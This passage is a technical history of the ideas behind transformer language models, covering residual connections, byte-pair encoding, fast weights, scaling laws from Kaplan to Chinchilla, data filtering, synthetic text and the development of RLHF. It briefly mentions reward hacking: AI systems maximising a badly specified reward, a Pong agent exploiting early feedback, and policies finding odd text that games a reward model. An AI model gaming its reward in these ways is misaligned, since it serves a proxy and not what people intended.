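Residual connections came from work on recognising objects in photographs. Better normalization had mostly dealt with shrinking signals, but deeper networks still did worse than shallower ones, even on the images they had trained on. In principle the extra layers could have done no harm by copying their input, but training did not find that solution. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer can pass its input on unchanged by outputting zero, which is easier to learn. The resulting network had 152 layers and won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57 percent, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

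The transformer uses the ungated form of skip connections, so the source subfield is image recognition, with recurrent networks as the ancestor. This is a close call, because a Highway Network with both gates fixed at one is exactly a residual network. Anyone who gives more weight to the idea than to the working form would credit Srivastava and colleagues.

Layer normalization, the ancestor of RMSNorm, came from work on recurrent networks. Google researchers had introduced batch normalization in 2015 and tested it on image recognition. It adjusts each number using that number's average over a batch of training examples, which works poorly in recurrent networks because sentences differ in length and few examples may reach the later positions. In 2016 Ba, Kiros and Hinton at the University of Toronto instead averaged over the numbers within one layer for a single example. Layer normalization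 subtracts this mean from each number and divides by the standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6) becomes about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean.

Jimmy Ba had also developed Adam, the optimizer used to train the first transformers, with Diederik Kingma. It came from stochastic optimization, the study of how to minimise a function from noisy samples of its slope. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the slope and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter in proportion to m/√v. So a parameter whose slope is steadily 0.001 moves as far as one whose slope is steadily 10, and developers don't have to find a separate step size for each part of the network. Kingma and Ba tested Adam on small problems such as classifying film reviews and handwritten digits. AdamW, the later version in Barnett's catalogue, changes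 how the optimizer keeps parameters from growing too large.

Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding in a programmers' magazine in 1994 as a way to compress files. The program finds the most common pair of adjacent bytes, replaces it everywhere with a byte that the file does not use, and repeats. In 2015 Sennrich, Haddow and Birch at the University of Edinburgh saw that the same procedure could help translation systems handle rare words, a problem that Bahdanau and colleagues had left for future work a year earlier. They started with single letters and merged the most common pairs into longer pieces. From a text with many instances of "low" and "lower", the program might first merge l and o, then lo and w. It can then write "lowest" as "low" plus smaller pieces, even if "lowest" never appeared in the text. The transformer's German system used about 37,000 such pieces. Barnett estimates that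 Sennrich and colleagues' experiments used about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a quarter of what the transformer experiments used.

The first transformer had no mixture-of-experts layers, though Noam Shazeer worked on both. Mixture of experts goes back to 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton were studying modular networks. A network that learns several subtasks can get worse at one while it learns another, so they trained separate small networks, called experts, and a gating network that learned how much to rely on each expert for a given input. They tested the system on distinguishing spoken vowels. All the experts ran on every input, so the method saved no computation.

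Early in 2017 Shazeer and colleagues put thousands of experts between the layers of an LSTM and ran only a few for each token. This let a model have many more parameters without a matching increase in computation. They tested the design on language modelling and translation. DeepSeek and Moonshot use this sparse form, which came from language modelling and descends from modular networks. In 2020 other Google researchers put sparse experts into a transformer with 600 billion parameters that translated a hundred languages into English.

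Residual connections, normalization and Adam remove obstacles that most deep networks face, so a researcher in 2016 could reasonably have expected them to spread to language. But a reader of the 1994 article on byte-pair encoding, which was about file compression, would have had no reason to expect its use in translation, let alone in general-purpose models. Even a correct forecast about the three training methods would have been of little use to someone practising differential progress, because they helped nearly every application of neural networks.

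### How language-model pretraining joined the transformer

Translation systems learn from sentences paired with human translations, which are scarce compared with ordinary text. Other researchers were trying to learn from ordinary text. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words, and the network also learned a vector for each word. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a much faster program that learned vectors by predicting a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Words with similar uses got similar vectors, which developers could use in programs for other tasks.

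A single vector per word cannot distinguish a river bank from a savings bank. Peters and colleagues published ELMo, which solved this, in February 2018. It ran LSTM language models over the whole sentence in both directions and used their hidden states as word vectors, so the vector for "bank" depended on its context. Adding ELMo's vectors improved the best results on six language tasks, but each task still needed its own network on top.

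ULMFiT, which Howard and Ruder had released a month earlier, reused the entire network. They took the idea from image recognition, where developers routinely trained a network on ImageNet and adapted it to a smaller problem. Howard and Ruder trained an LSTM to predict the next word on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, then on text from the target domain, and finally trained it to classify documents. In their most striking result, a model trained with 100 labelled examples and additional unlabelled text matched one trained on 10,000 labelled examples without pretraining. Dai and Le at Google had tried a similar approach in 2015, pretraining on less general data.

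The two lines of work met in June 2018, when Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released GPT. A year earlier, Radford had trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its internal numbers tracked whether a review was favourable. GPT used a transformer instead. Because it only had to continue text, it used the masked decoder without the encoder, a simplification other Google researchers had already used to write Wikipedia articles. Radford and colleagues pretrained it on over 7,000 unpublished books, using byte-pair encoding and Adam, then adapted it to each task with only small additions. GPT set new records on 9 of 12 tasks.

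The masked decoder suited pretraining well because it can learn from about a thousand predictions in one pass over a thousand-token passage, whereas an LSTM has to compute them in order.

Bahdanau and colleagues had come close to the combination in 2014. While describing their data, they mentioned in passing that someone might pretrain an encoder on a much larger collection of text in one language. By early 2018 the transformer was public and pretraining had produced strong results with LSTMs, so combining them was an obvious next step. BERT, Google's pretrained transformer, followed GPT by only four months, which suggests that without GPT, pretrained transformers would have arrived only months later. It is less clear who else would have kept making the model larger, as OpenAI did.

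### The claim for fast weight programmers

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the Technical University of Munich in 1991, has long argued that his group published the first kind of transformer that year. He repeated the claim in a June 2026 essay and made similar ones about pretraining, residual connections and other methods. *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter post by akmaier about the essay, argues that the 1991 work deserves more credit but distinguishes inventing a method from making it work at scale.

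The claim about transformers rests on fast weight programmers. An ordinary network's parameters, or weights, stay fixed once training ends. In Schmidhuber's system, one network learns to change the weights of another as the system reads a sequence, so these weights serve as short-term memory. His 1992 paper, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, presents this as an alternative to recurrent networks, and one that might store information more efficiently. He tested it in two experiments that required the system to remember information over an unknown delay.

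The mathematical link is easiest to see in the earlier example. If the program skips both the softmax and the scaling, it weights the values by the plain dot products 2, 4 and 0, and the output is 2 × (10, 0) + 4 × (0, 10) = (20, 40). It can get the same answer without keeping the individual keys and values. For each token, it multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a small matrix, and adds this to a running total W:

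Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

After the three tokens, the rows of W are (20, 0, 40, 0) and (0, 10, 30, 20). Multiplying W by the query (1, 2, 0, 1) gives (20, 40) again. W has eight numbers, the fast weights, whether the program has read three tokens or three million. Schmidhuber published the rule for updating them in 1991, except that his version also applies a simple function to the keys and queries. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proved the equivalence for linear attention, which other researchers had proposed in 2020 to speed up transformers.

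The equivalence does not extend to the 2017 transformer, which uses softmax. Softmax applies an exponential to each score separately, so the program must keep every key to compare it with the next query. This makes the memory grow but lets the network pick out one token sharply from thousands. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, acknowledge that the basic linear version performs much worse in practice, even though Irie co-authored the equivalence proof. Schmidhuber can fairly be credited with having unnormalised linear attention in 1991, but not the transformer.

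The evidence that the 1991 work influenced the transformer is weak. Neither Bahdanau and colleagues nor Vaswani and colleagues cite any paper on fast weights. They might have known of the idea without citing it, and a 2016 paper by Ba and others had already connected a form of fast weights to attention. But Bahdanau and colleagues describe a different origin for their method, in the problem of the single-vector bottleneck and in Graves's handwriting network. Schmidhuber's group did influence both papers through the LSTM, which both cite and which was the standard the transformer had to beat.

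The algebra is also older than Schmidhuber's work. Irie and Gershman trace it to a 1964 result on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and note that Teuvo Kohonen's 1972 model of memory stored and retrieved pairs in the same way. Schmidhuber added a network that learns, by gradient descent, what to write into the memory. This substantial contribution gives recurrent-network research a good claim to share the credit for linear attention with the researchers who rederived it in 2020.

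Fast weights did influence later models. The running total has a flaw, which is that writing a new value under an old key adds to what is there. If the memory holds 10 under some key and the new value is 4, a lookup returns 14. Schlag and colleagues therefore proposed DeltaNet, which first looks up the stored value and then writes only the difference:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + η(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

With η = 1 and a key of length one, the lookup now returns 4. Other researchers added a gate that lets old entries fade. The result, Gated DeltaNet, is the basis of Kimi K3's linear attention.

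## Scaling recipes: learning curves, speech recognition and data engineering

Once pretrained transformers worked, developers could improve them by adding parameters, training on more text, or both. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model several times to find the best combination, so developers train many small models, fit an equation called a scaling law to the results, and use it to plan the large run. The plan for dividing compute between parameters and text is called a scaling recipe.

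Most scaling laws are power laws, in which the error is proportional to x^−b. Here x might be the number of training examples, parameters or operations. Each doubling of x multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^−b, so the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

### Learning curves before large models

At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, had to decide whether a new network for reading handwritten digits deserved three weeks of training on all 60,000 examples. They assumed that, as the number of examples l grows, the error on new digits falls towards a floor a, while the error on the training digits rises towards the same floor:

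test error = a + b/l^α  and  training error = a − b/l^α

Adding the two gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b/l^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a few short runs are enough to estimate all three constants. After runs on up to 12,000 examples, the formula predicted that the new network's error on the full set would be less than half the old network's. They then trained it on the full set, and the result was close to the prediction. They also warned against picking whichever network did best on a small sample, because the ranking could change with more data.

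The theory came partly from statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from that of its many particles. Physicists treated a network's many weights similarly and calculated that the exponent α should lie between 1/2 and 1. Müller, Finke and colleagues tested related predictions on a supercomputer in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* and found that the error of small networks eventually fell in proportion to 1/l. The theoretical exponents later proved much too optimistic for large networks and real data.

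Language researchers were slower to try more data. Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft and wondered whether to look for a better algorithm or just use more text (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001). The task was choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Edited text nearly always contains the right word, so they could get a billion words of training examples without paying anyone to label them. Language models can learn from ordinary text for the same reason.

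Researchers had previously used at most about a million words for this task, but all four of Banko and Brill's learning programs were still improving at a billion words. Combining the programs' answers by vote helped when there was little data but lowered accuracy on the largest collections. Banko and Brill suggested that the field put more effort into building large collections and less into comparing algorithms on small ones.

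### Speech recognition at Baidu

*Deep Speech* (2014), by speech researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, describes two challenges, building large labelled training sets and training networks large enough to use them. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reports that the word error rate fell from 29.2 percent after training on 120 hours of English speech to 13.8 percent with 1,200 hours and 8.5 percent with 12,000. To train on that much speech, the team wrote its own version of all-reduce, a supercomputing operation that tensor parallelism also uses, and this made training 2.5 times as fast.

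*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to translation, language modelling and image recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. The team trained networks on successively larger portions of each dataset and looked for the best model size at each step. In every field, the error fell as a power law of the amount of data. The exponent was about 0.30 for speech, 0.31 for images, 0.13 for translation and 0.066 for predicting words. Four times the data would halve the error with the exponent of 0.5 that some theory predicted, but halving the loss with an exponent of 0.066 would take nearly 40,000 times the data.

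Better network designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. For example, two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and then scale up the best one. This works only if a better design reduces error by about the same proportion at every scale, which was not the case in Banko and Brill's earlier voting experiment.

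Hestness and colleagues measured how error changed with the amount of data when the model was allowed to grow too. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues modeled error as the sum of a term that shrinks with data, a term that shrinks with model size and a constant. They fitted this formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the data. On the main image and text datasets, its predictions for larger runs were off by less than 5 percent on average.

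### OpenAI's recipe

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to transformers and added training compute as a variable. Jared Kaplan was a physicist, and his co-author Dario Amodei had worked on Deep Speech 2. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, but with plenty of data and training, doubling the number of parameters lowered it by about 5 percent.

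They then looked for the best model size at each level of compute C. They found that the number of parameters N should grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text, and stop training long before the model has learned all it can. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. The recipe influenced the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens.

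The same paper showed that the recipe could not work indefinitely. The recipe increased data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what the separate law for data allowed. The two laws contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, although Kaplan and colleagues thought that figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with over 400 models, most of them larger than those in the OpenAI study. They used three methods, and one of them shows especially clearly how a recipe comes out of small runs:

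1. Fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes with it. Since compute is about 6ND, a larger model gets fewer tokens.
2. Plot the final loss against model size. The curve is a valley, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest see too little text. Record the size at the bottom.
3. Repeat with larger budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
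4. Fit a power law through the lowest points and extend it to the budget of the planned model.

This method gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens, so both should grow at nearly the same rate. The other two methods gave parameter exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

Another of the methods used a formula with the same terms as Rosenfeld and colleagues':

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because text cannot be predicted with certainty. The other terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split of compute between parameters and data, which satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The optimal N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the exponent is one half if α and β are equal.

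The two recipes give quite different plans. For 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that Kaplan's recipe would give a model with 4.68 billion parameters and their own would give one with 2.86 billion. Dividing the compute by six times the number of parameters gives the number of training tokens. If the budget is 576 times larger, at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train Gopher, Kaplan's recipe multiplies the parameters by 576^0.73, or about 104, and the tokens by 5.6. The newer recipe multiplies both by √576 = 24.

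| Compute (FLOP) | Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Kaplan | 4.68 billion | 36 billion | 7.6 |
| 10²¹ | Chinchilla | 2.86 billion | 58 billion | 20 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | Kaplan | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.4 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | Chinchilla | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The formula shows why the larger model does worse. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a version with constants that the research group Epoch AI refitted after finding small errors in the original. With those constants, going from 69 to 485 billion parameters cuts the first penalty from 0.082 to 0.042, but the shortage of text raises the second from 0.075 to 0.154. The total loss rises from 1.97 to 2.01.

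Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe at both scales. At 10²¹ FLOP, a model close to the size they recommended outperformed one close to the size Kaplan's recipe recommended. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every task. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so even DeepMind had not fully followed Kaplan's recipe.

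### Why the recipes disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the model at each step. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and took the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. The learning rate was still high at that point, so short runs looked worse than they could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

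The explanation was plausible, but Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that it accounted for little of the gap. They reproduced the older result and then changed one part of the procedure at a time, in over 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Procedure | Exponent |
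|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, but tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their raw exponent, 0.88, for the effects of batch size.

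The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for little of a large model's compute, but leaving it out of the count omitted roughly 90 percent of the compute in the smallest models. The warm-up also hurt small models most. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than some of them should have trained in total, so they needed extra text to get past it. Both mistakes made the best model size seem to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

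Pearce and Song attribute more of the error to how parameters were counted. They trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs twice, getting an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting explains only about two fifths of the difference. The studies used different models and counted slightly different things, so the exact shares are uncertain, but both found that learning-rate decay had only a small effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still attributes the error to extrapolating from unfinished training runs.

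Correcting the warm-up and tuning the optimizer improved small models substantially but large ones only slightly. Kaplan and colleagues' large models could therefore seem well trained even though faults in the small runs distorted the trend line that other developers extended to much larger runs.

Extrapolation can still work very well when developers keep their methods consistent. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But predicting the loss is not the same as predicting particular skills, and Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in capability.

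### Cleaning text from the web

The Chinchilla recipe made text more valuable, but much of the text on the web is menus, advertisements and copies of other pages. Many of the methods for cleaning it came from people working on other problems.

Deep Speech 2 started with thousands of hours of recordings whose transcripts were unreliable. It used an existing speech network to align the words with the sound, then cut the recordings at silences into clips of about seven seconds. For several thousand clips, it compared the existing transcript with one written by a paid transcriber, labelled the existing one good or bad, and trained a simple classifier on those labels to recognise bad transcripts. On the English recordings, filtering cut the transcripts' error rate from 17 to 5 percent and kept more than half the clips. Developers of language models now do much the same with web pages, by having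 people or a strong model judge a sample and then training a small classifier to judge the rest.

Multilingual text processing contributed another filter. In 2019 Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook built CCNet to collect clean text in many languages, including ones with little good text online. The program removed repeated paragraphs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, identified each page's language, and measured how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia in that language could predict the page. Pages the model predicted poorly were less likely to be well-written prose. Meta later used CCNet to prepare data for the first Llama.

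OpenAI had first used Reddit users' votes to select web pages, and Kaplan and colleagues trained on pages linked from posts that had received at least three points. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out Common Crawl pages resembling this collection and other trusted text. This filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Because such a filter keeps text that resembles the examples its developers chose, it can discard good writing in an unfamiliar style.

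Deduplication came from web search. In 1997 Andrei Broder and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation, which ran the search engine AltaVista, needed to find near-copies among millions of pages without comparing every pair in full. Their method treats a page as a set of short word sequences. A hash function gives each sequence an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the page's lowest number. If two pages share 80 percent of all the sequences found in either, the chance that their lowest numbers match is also 80 percent. With 100 hash functions, about 80 of the lowest numbers will match, so the program can estimate the overlap from 100 numbers per page.

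In 2021, Lee and colleagues at Google found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in a popular training set for language models. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Deduplication thus protected privacy and also made training more efficient, a small case of capability spillover.

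### Text written by models

Banko and Brill had also tried letting programs label their own training data. They trained ten versions of a classifier on a million words and used them to label more text, keeping only the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent with 100 million words of text, but fell to 95.9 percent with 500 million. When they instead accepted every label from a single model, accuracy at 500 million words was 76 percent.

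Machine translation provided a more lasting method. In 2015 Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, who also brought byte-pair encoding to translation, used a German-to-English system to translate plentiful German text that had no English version. They then trained an English-to-German system on the resulting pairs. The machine-translated English could be clumsy, but the system still learned to produce German from text written by people. This technique, called back-translation, makes machine translation the subfield where synthetic training text originated.

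Language-model developers later generated both sides. In 2023 Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a small programming model, partly on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. They also had GPT-4 rate the educational value of a sample of code, then trained a classifier on those ratings to filter a much larger collection. Moonshot used a model to rephrase some of Kimi K2's best training text, so that K2 could train on the same facts repeatedly without memorising the wording. Text from a stronger model can pass on some of that model's skill, but the recipient's training compute does not include the compute used for the stronger model.

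### How recipes changed by 2026

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a popular model may process trillions of tokens after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how developers deliberately far exceed that ratio to get small models that are cheap to run. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 35-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.65 trillion tokens, over 100 per parameter. Training would take 30 percent more compute, but processing each token afterward would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens after training.

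Planning such models takes more varied experiments. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), formulas fitted only to runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters predicted runs at other ratios poorly. Chinchilla's formula explained 78 percent of the variation on average, and Kaplan's 50 percent. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both formulas. On one large set of runs, its error in extrapolating to bigger models was about two thirds lower than Chinchilla's, but its most distant predictions were barely better.

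Developers now also have to decide how much compute to use for reinforcement learning. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model's accuracy on mathematics rose steadily each time the compute for reinforcement learning was multiplied, and also rose with the compute the model used to reason before answering. A year later Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how to predict the results of reinforcement learning. Scores followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Many changes to the method only helped a model approach the ceiling faster, but others changed the ceiling, and a method that led in short runs could fall behind in long ones.

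Compute at the time of use can partly replace training compute. In 2021, Andy Jones found that programs trained with ten times more compute could play the board game Hex equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during the game. For language models, the simplest way to use more compute is to make repeated attempts. A model that solves a problem in 10 percent of independent attempts has an 88 percent chance of at least one success in 20. Repeated attempts are especially useful when a computer can check the answers. A test for dangerous capabilities that allows only one attempt, or little time to reason, can therefore miss what the same model could do with more attempts or time.

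## Reinforcement learning from feedback: control, games and preference research

Scaling recipes mostly concern pretraining, where a model imitates existing text. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. This doesn't require examples of the right answer, so a model can in principle perform a task better than the examples in the text it learned from. Frontier developers use two main forms in post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

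### Learning from a score

Much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning comes from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines running as they should. In the 1950s Richard Bellman worked out how to choose a series of actions when some of the reward comes later. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the field from this work to programs that learned backgammon and Atari games. These control and game problems have a clear measure of success, such as the energy a machine uses or a game's score. Lambert and colleagues warn that developers now apply the same methods to human preferences, which change over time and have no agreed measure.

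A rule from 1992 still underlies the training of language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered networks whose outputs are partly random. After each trial, his REINFORCE rule changes every weight w by

Δw = α(r − b) · ∂ln p/∂w

Here p is the probability the network gave to the output it produced, r is the reward, α sets the step size, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward. The network becomes more likely to produce that output again if the reward is above the baseline, and less likely if the reward is below it. Williams proved that these weight changes increase the expected reward on average, although the program never calculates how the expected reward depends on the weights.

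He also gave a version for tasks with many steps and a single reward at the end. A language model's answer fits this description, with each token as a step. Because a single reward for the whole answer does not show which tokens helped, learning can take a great many trials.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes this kind of learning more stable. Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published it in 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO reuses each batch of trials for several updates but limits how much the batch can change the network. With a limit of 20 percent, PPO stops raising the probability of a successful action once it reaches 1.2 times what it was when the program collected the trials. PPO normally also trains a second network, the critic, whose reward predictions serve as the baseline.

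### Rewards from people

Tasks such as doing a backflip or writing a good summary have no built-in score. A person can supply the reward instead, as animal trainers do, and earlier researchers had trained robotic dogs this way. But a person can't keep this up for a program that needs thousands of hours of practice.

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the move it expected the person to like most. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. In a 2009 follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone explained that the program pursued only immediate approval because an attentive trainer already takes a move's later effects into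 account. They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, which would change the signals it has to predict.

Comparing two things is often easier than scoring each one consistently. In 1952, the statisticians Bradley and Terry published a model of paired comparisons that gives every item a hidden score. The gap between two items' scores determines how likely a judge is to prefer one to the other. Chess ratings work in much the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relates the Bradley-Terry model to choice models, which economists use to infer from people's choices how much they value things.

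By 2012 at least two groups had combined such comparisons with reinforcement learning, on small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who worked mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, made the approach work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Part of their motivation was the concern that an AI system might maximise a badly chosen reward without doing what people wanted.

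In their experiments, a person watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. One network learned a reward function that predicted these choices, and another learned to act in ways that scored well on it. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The program failed to beat the first level of Q*bert, but in the racing game Enduro it did better than the same kind of program trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

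People had to give feedback throughout training. When they made all their comparisons at the start, a Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the feedback for an Atari run still cost only about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

RLHF's source subfield is AI safety if we judge by the problem Christiano and colleagues were trying to solve, but the method grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning. One could reasonably give that older field equal credit, since Christiano and colleagues said that the basic approach was not new and that their main contribution was scaling it up.

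### How RLHF works on a language model

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Developers take a pretrained model, train it on examples of good answers, and keep a copy as the reference model.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score.
4. Reinforcement learning, typically PPO, trains the first model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

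Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the last three steps. In step 3, the reward model's scores r_A and r_B give the probability that a person prefers answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The loss is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability for A is 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way about 2.7 times as hard. Adding ten to both scores would not change the loss, so developers have to choose where to put zero.

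The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people have compared. Without a penalty, training can find strange text that happens to score well. The final reward for an answer y is therefore

R = r − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability the current model gives the answer, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1. A sensible answer with a score of 2.0 that has become 20 times more probable loses 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30, which leaves 1.70. A bizarre answer with a score of 3.0 that has become a million times more probable loses 1.38 and ends up lower, at 1.62. OpenAI's researchers took this penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to train networks to compose music.

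A single score also limits which preferences the reward model can represent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match those preferences, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. When labellers disagree, the scores depend on whom the developer asked and how it combined their answers.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, in each of which a labeller chose among four continuations of a passage, people preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time. The method worked less well for summarization, where even models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler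 and colleagues thought that labellers might have been checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to the article's first three sentences.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their labellers, who then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time. People preferred summaries of Reddit posts by the paper's 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between human feedback and imitation among the models with 6.7 billion parameters.

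*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to almost anything OpenAI's customers might ask. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story prompts, while the new model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

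Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, trained GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, and then collected rankings of the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for training the reward model. The last stage, PPO, used another 31,000 prompts and needed no new human labels.

The best-known result is that labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion that had only been pretrained, even when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. For the main results, labellers compared every model's answers with those of a third model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained on human-written answers but without reinforcement learning. The small InstructGPT won more of these comparisons than the pretrained GPT-3 did, which is a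 much weaker result than beating the third model would have been.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was also given a prompt meant to make it more helpful. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this improvement, because training on human-written answers had already improved GPT-3 considerably. The reinforcement learning run, which used PPO, took 1.6 percent as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

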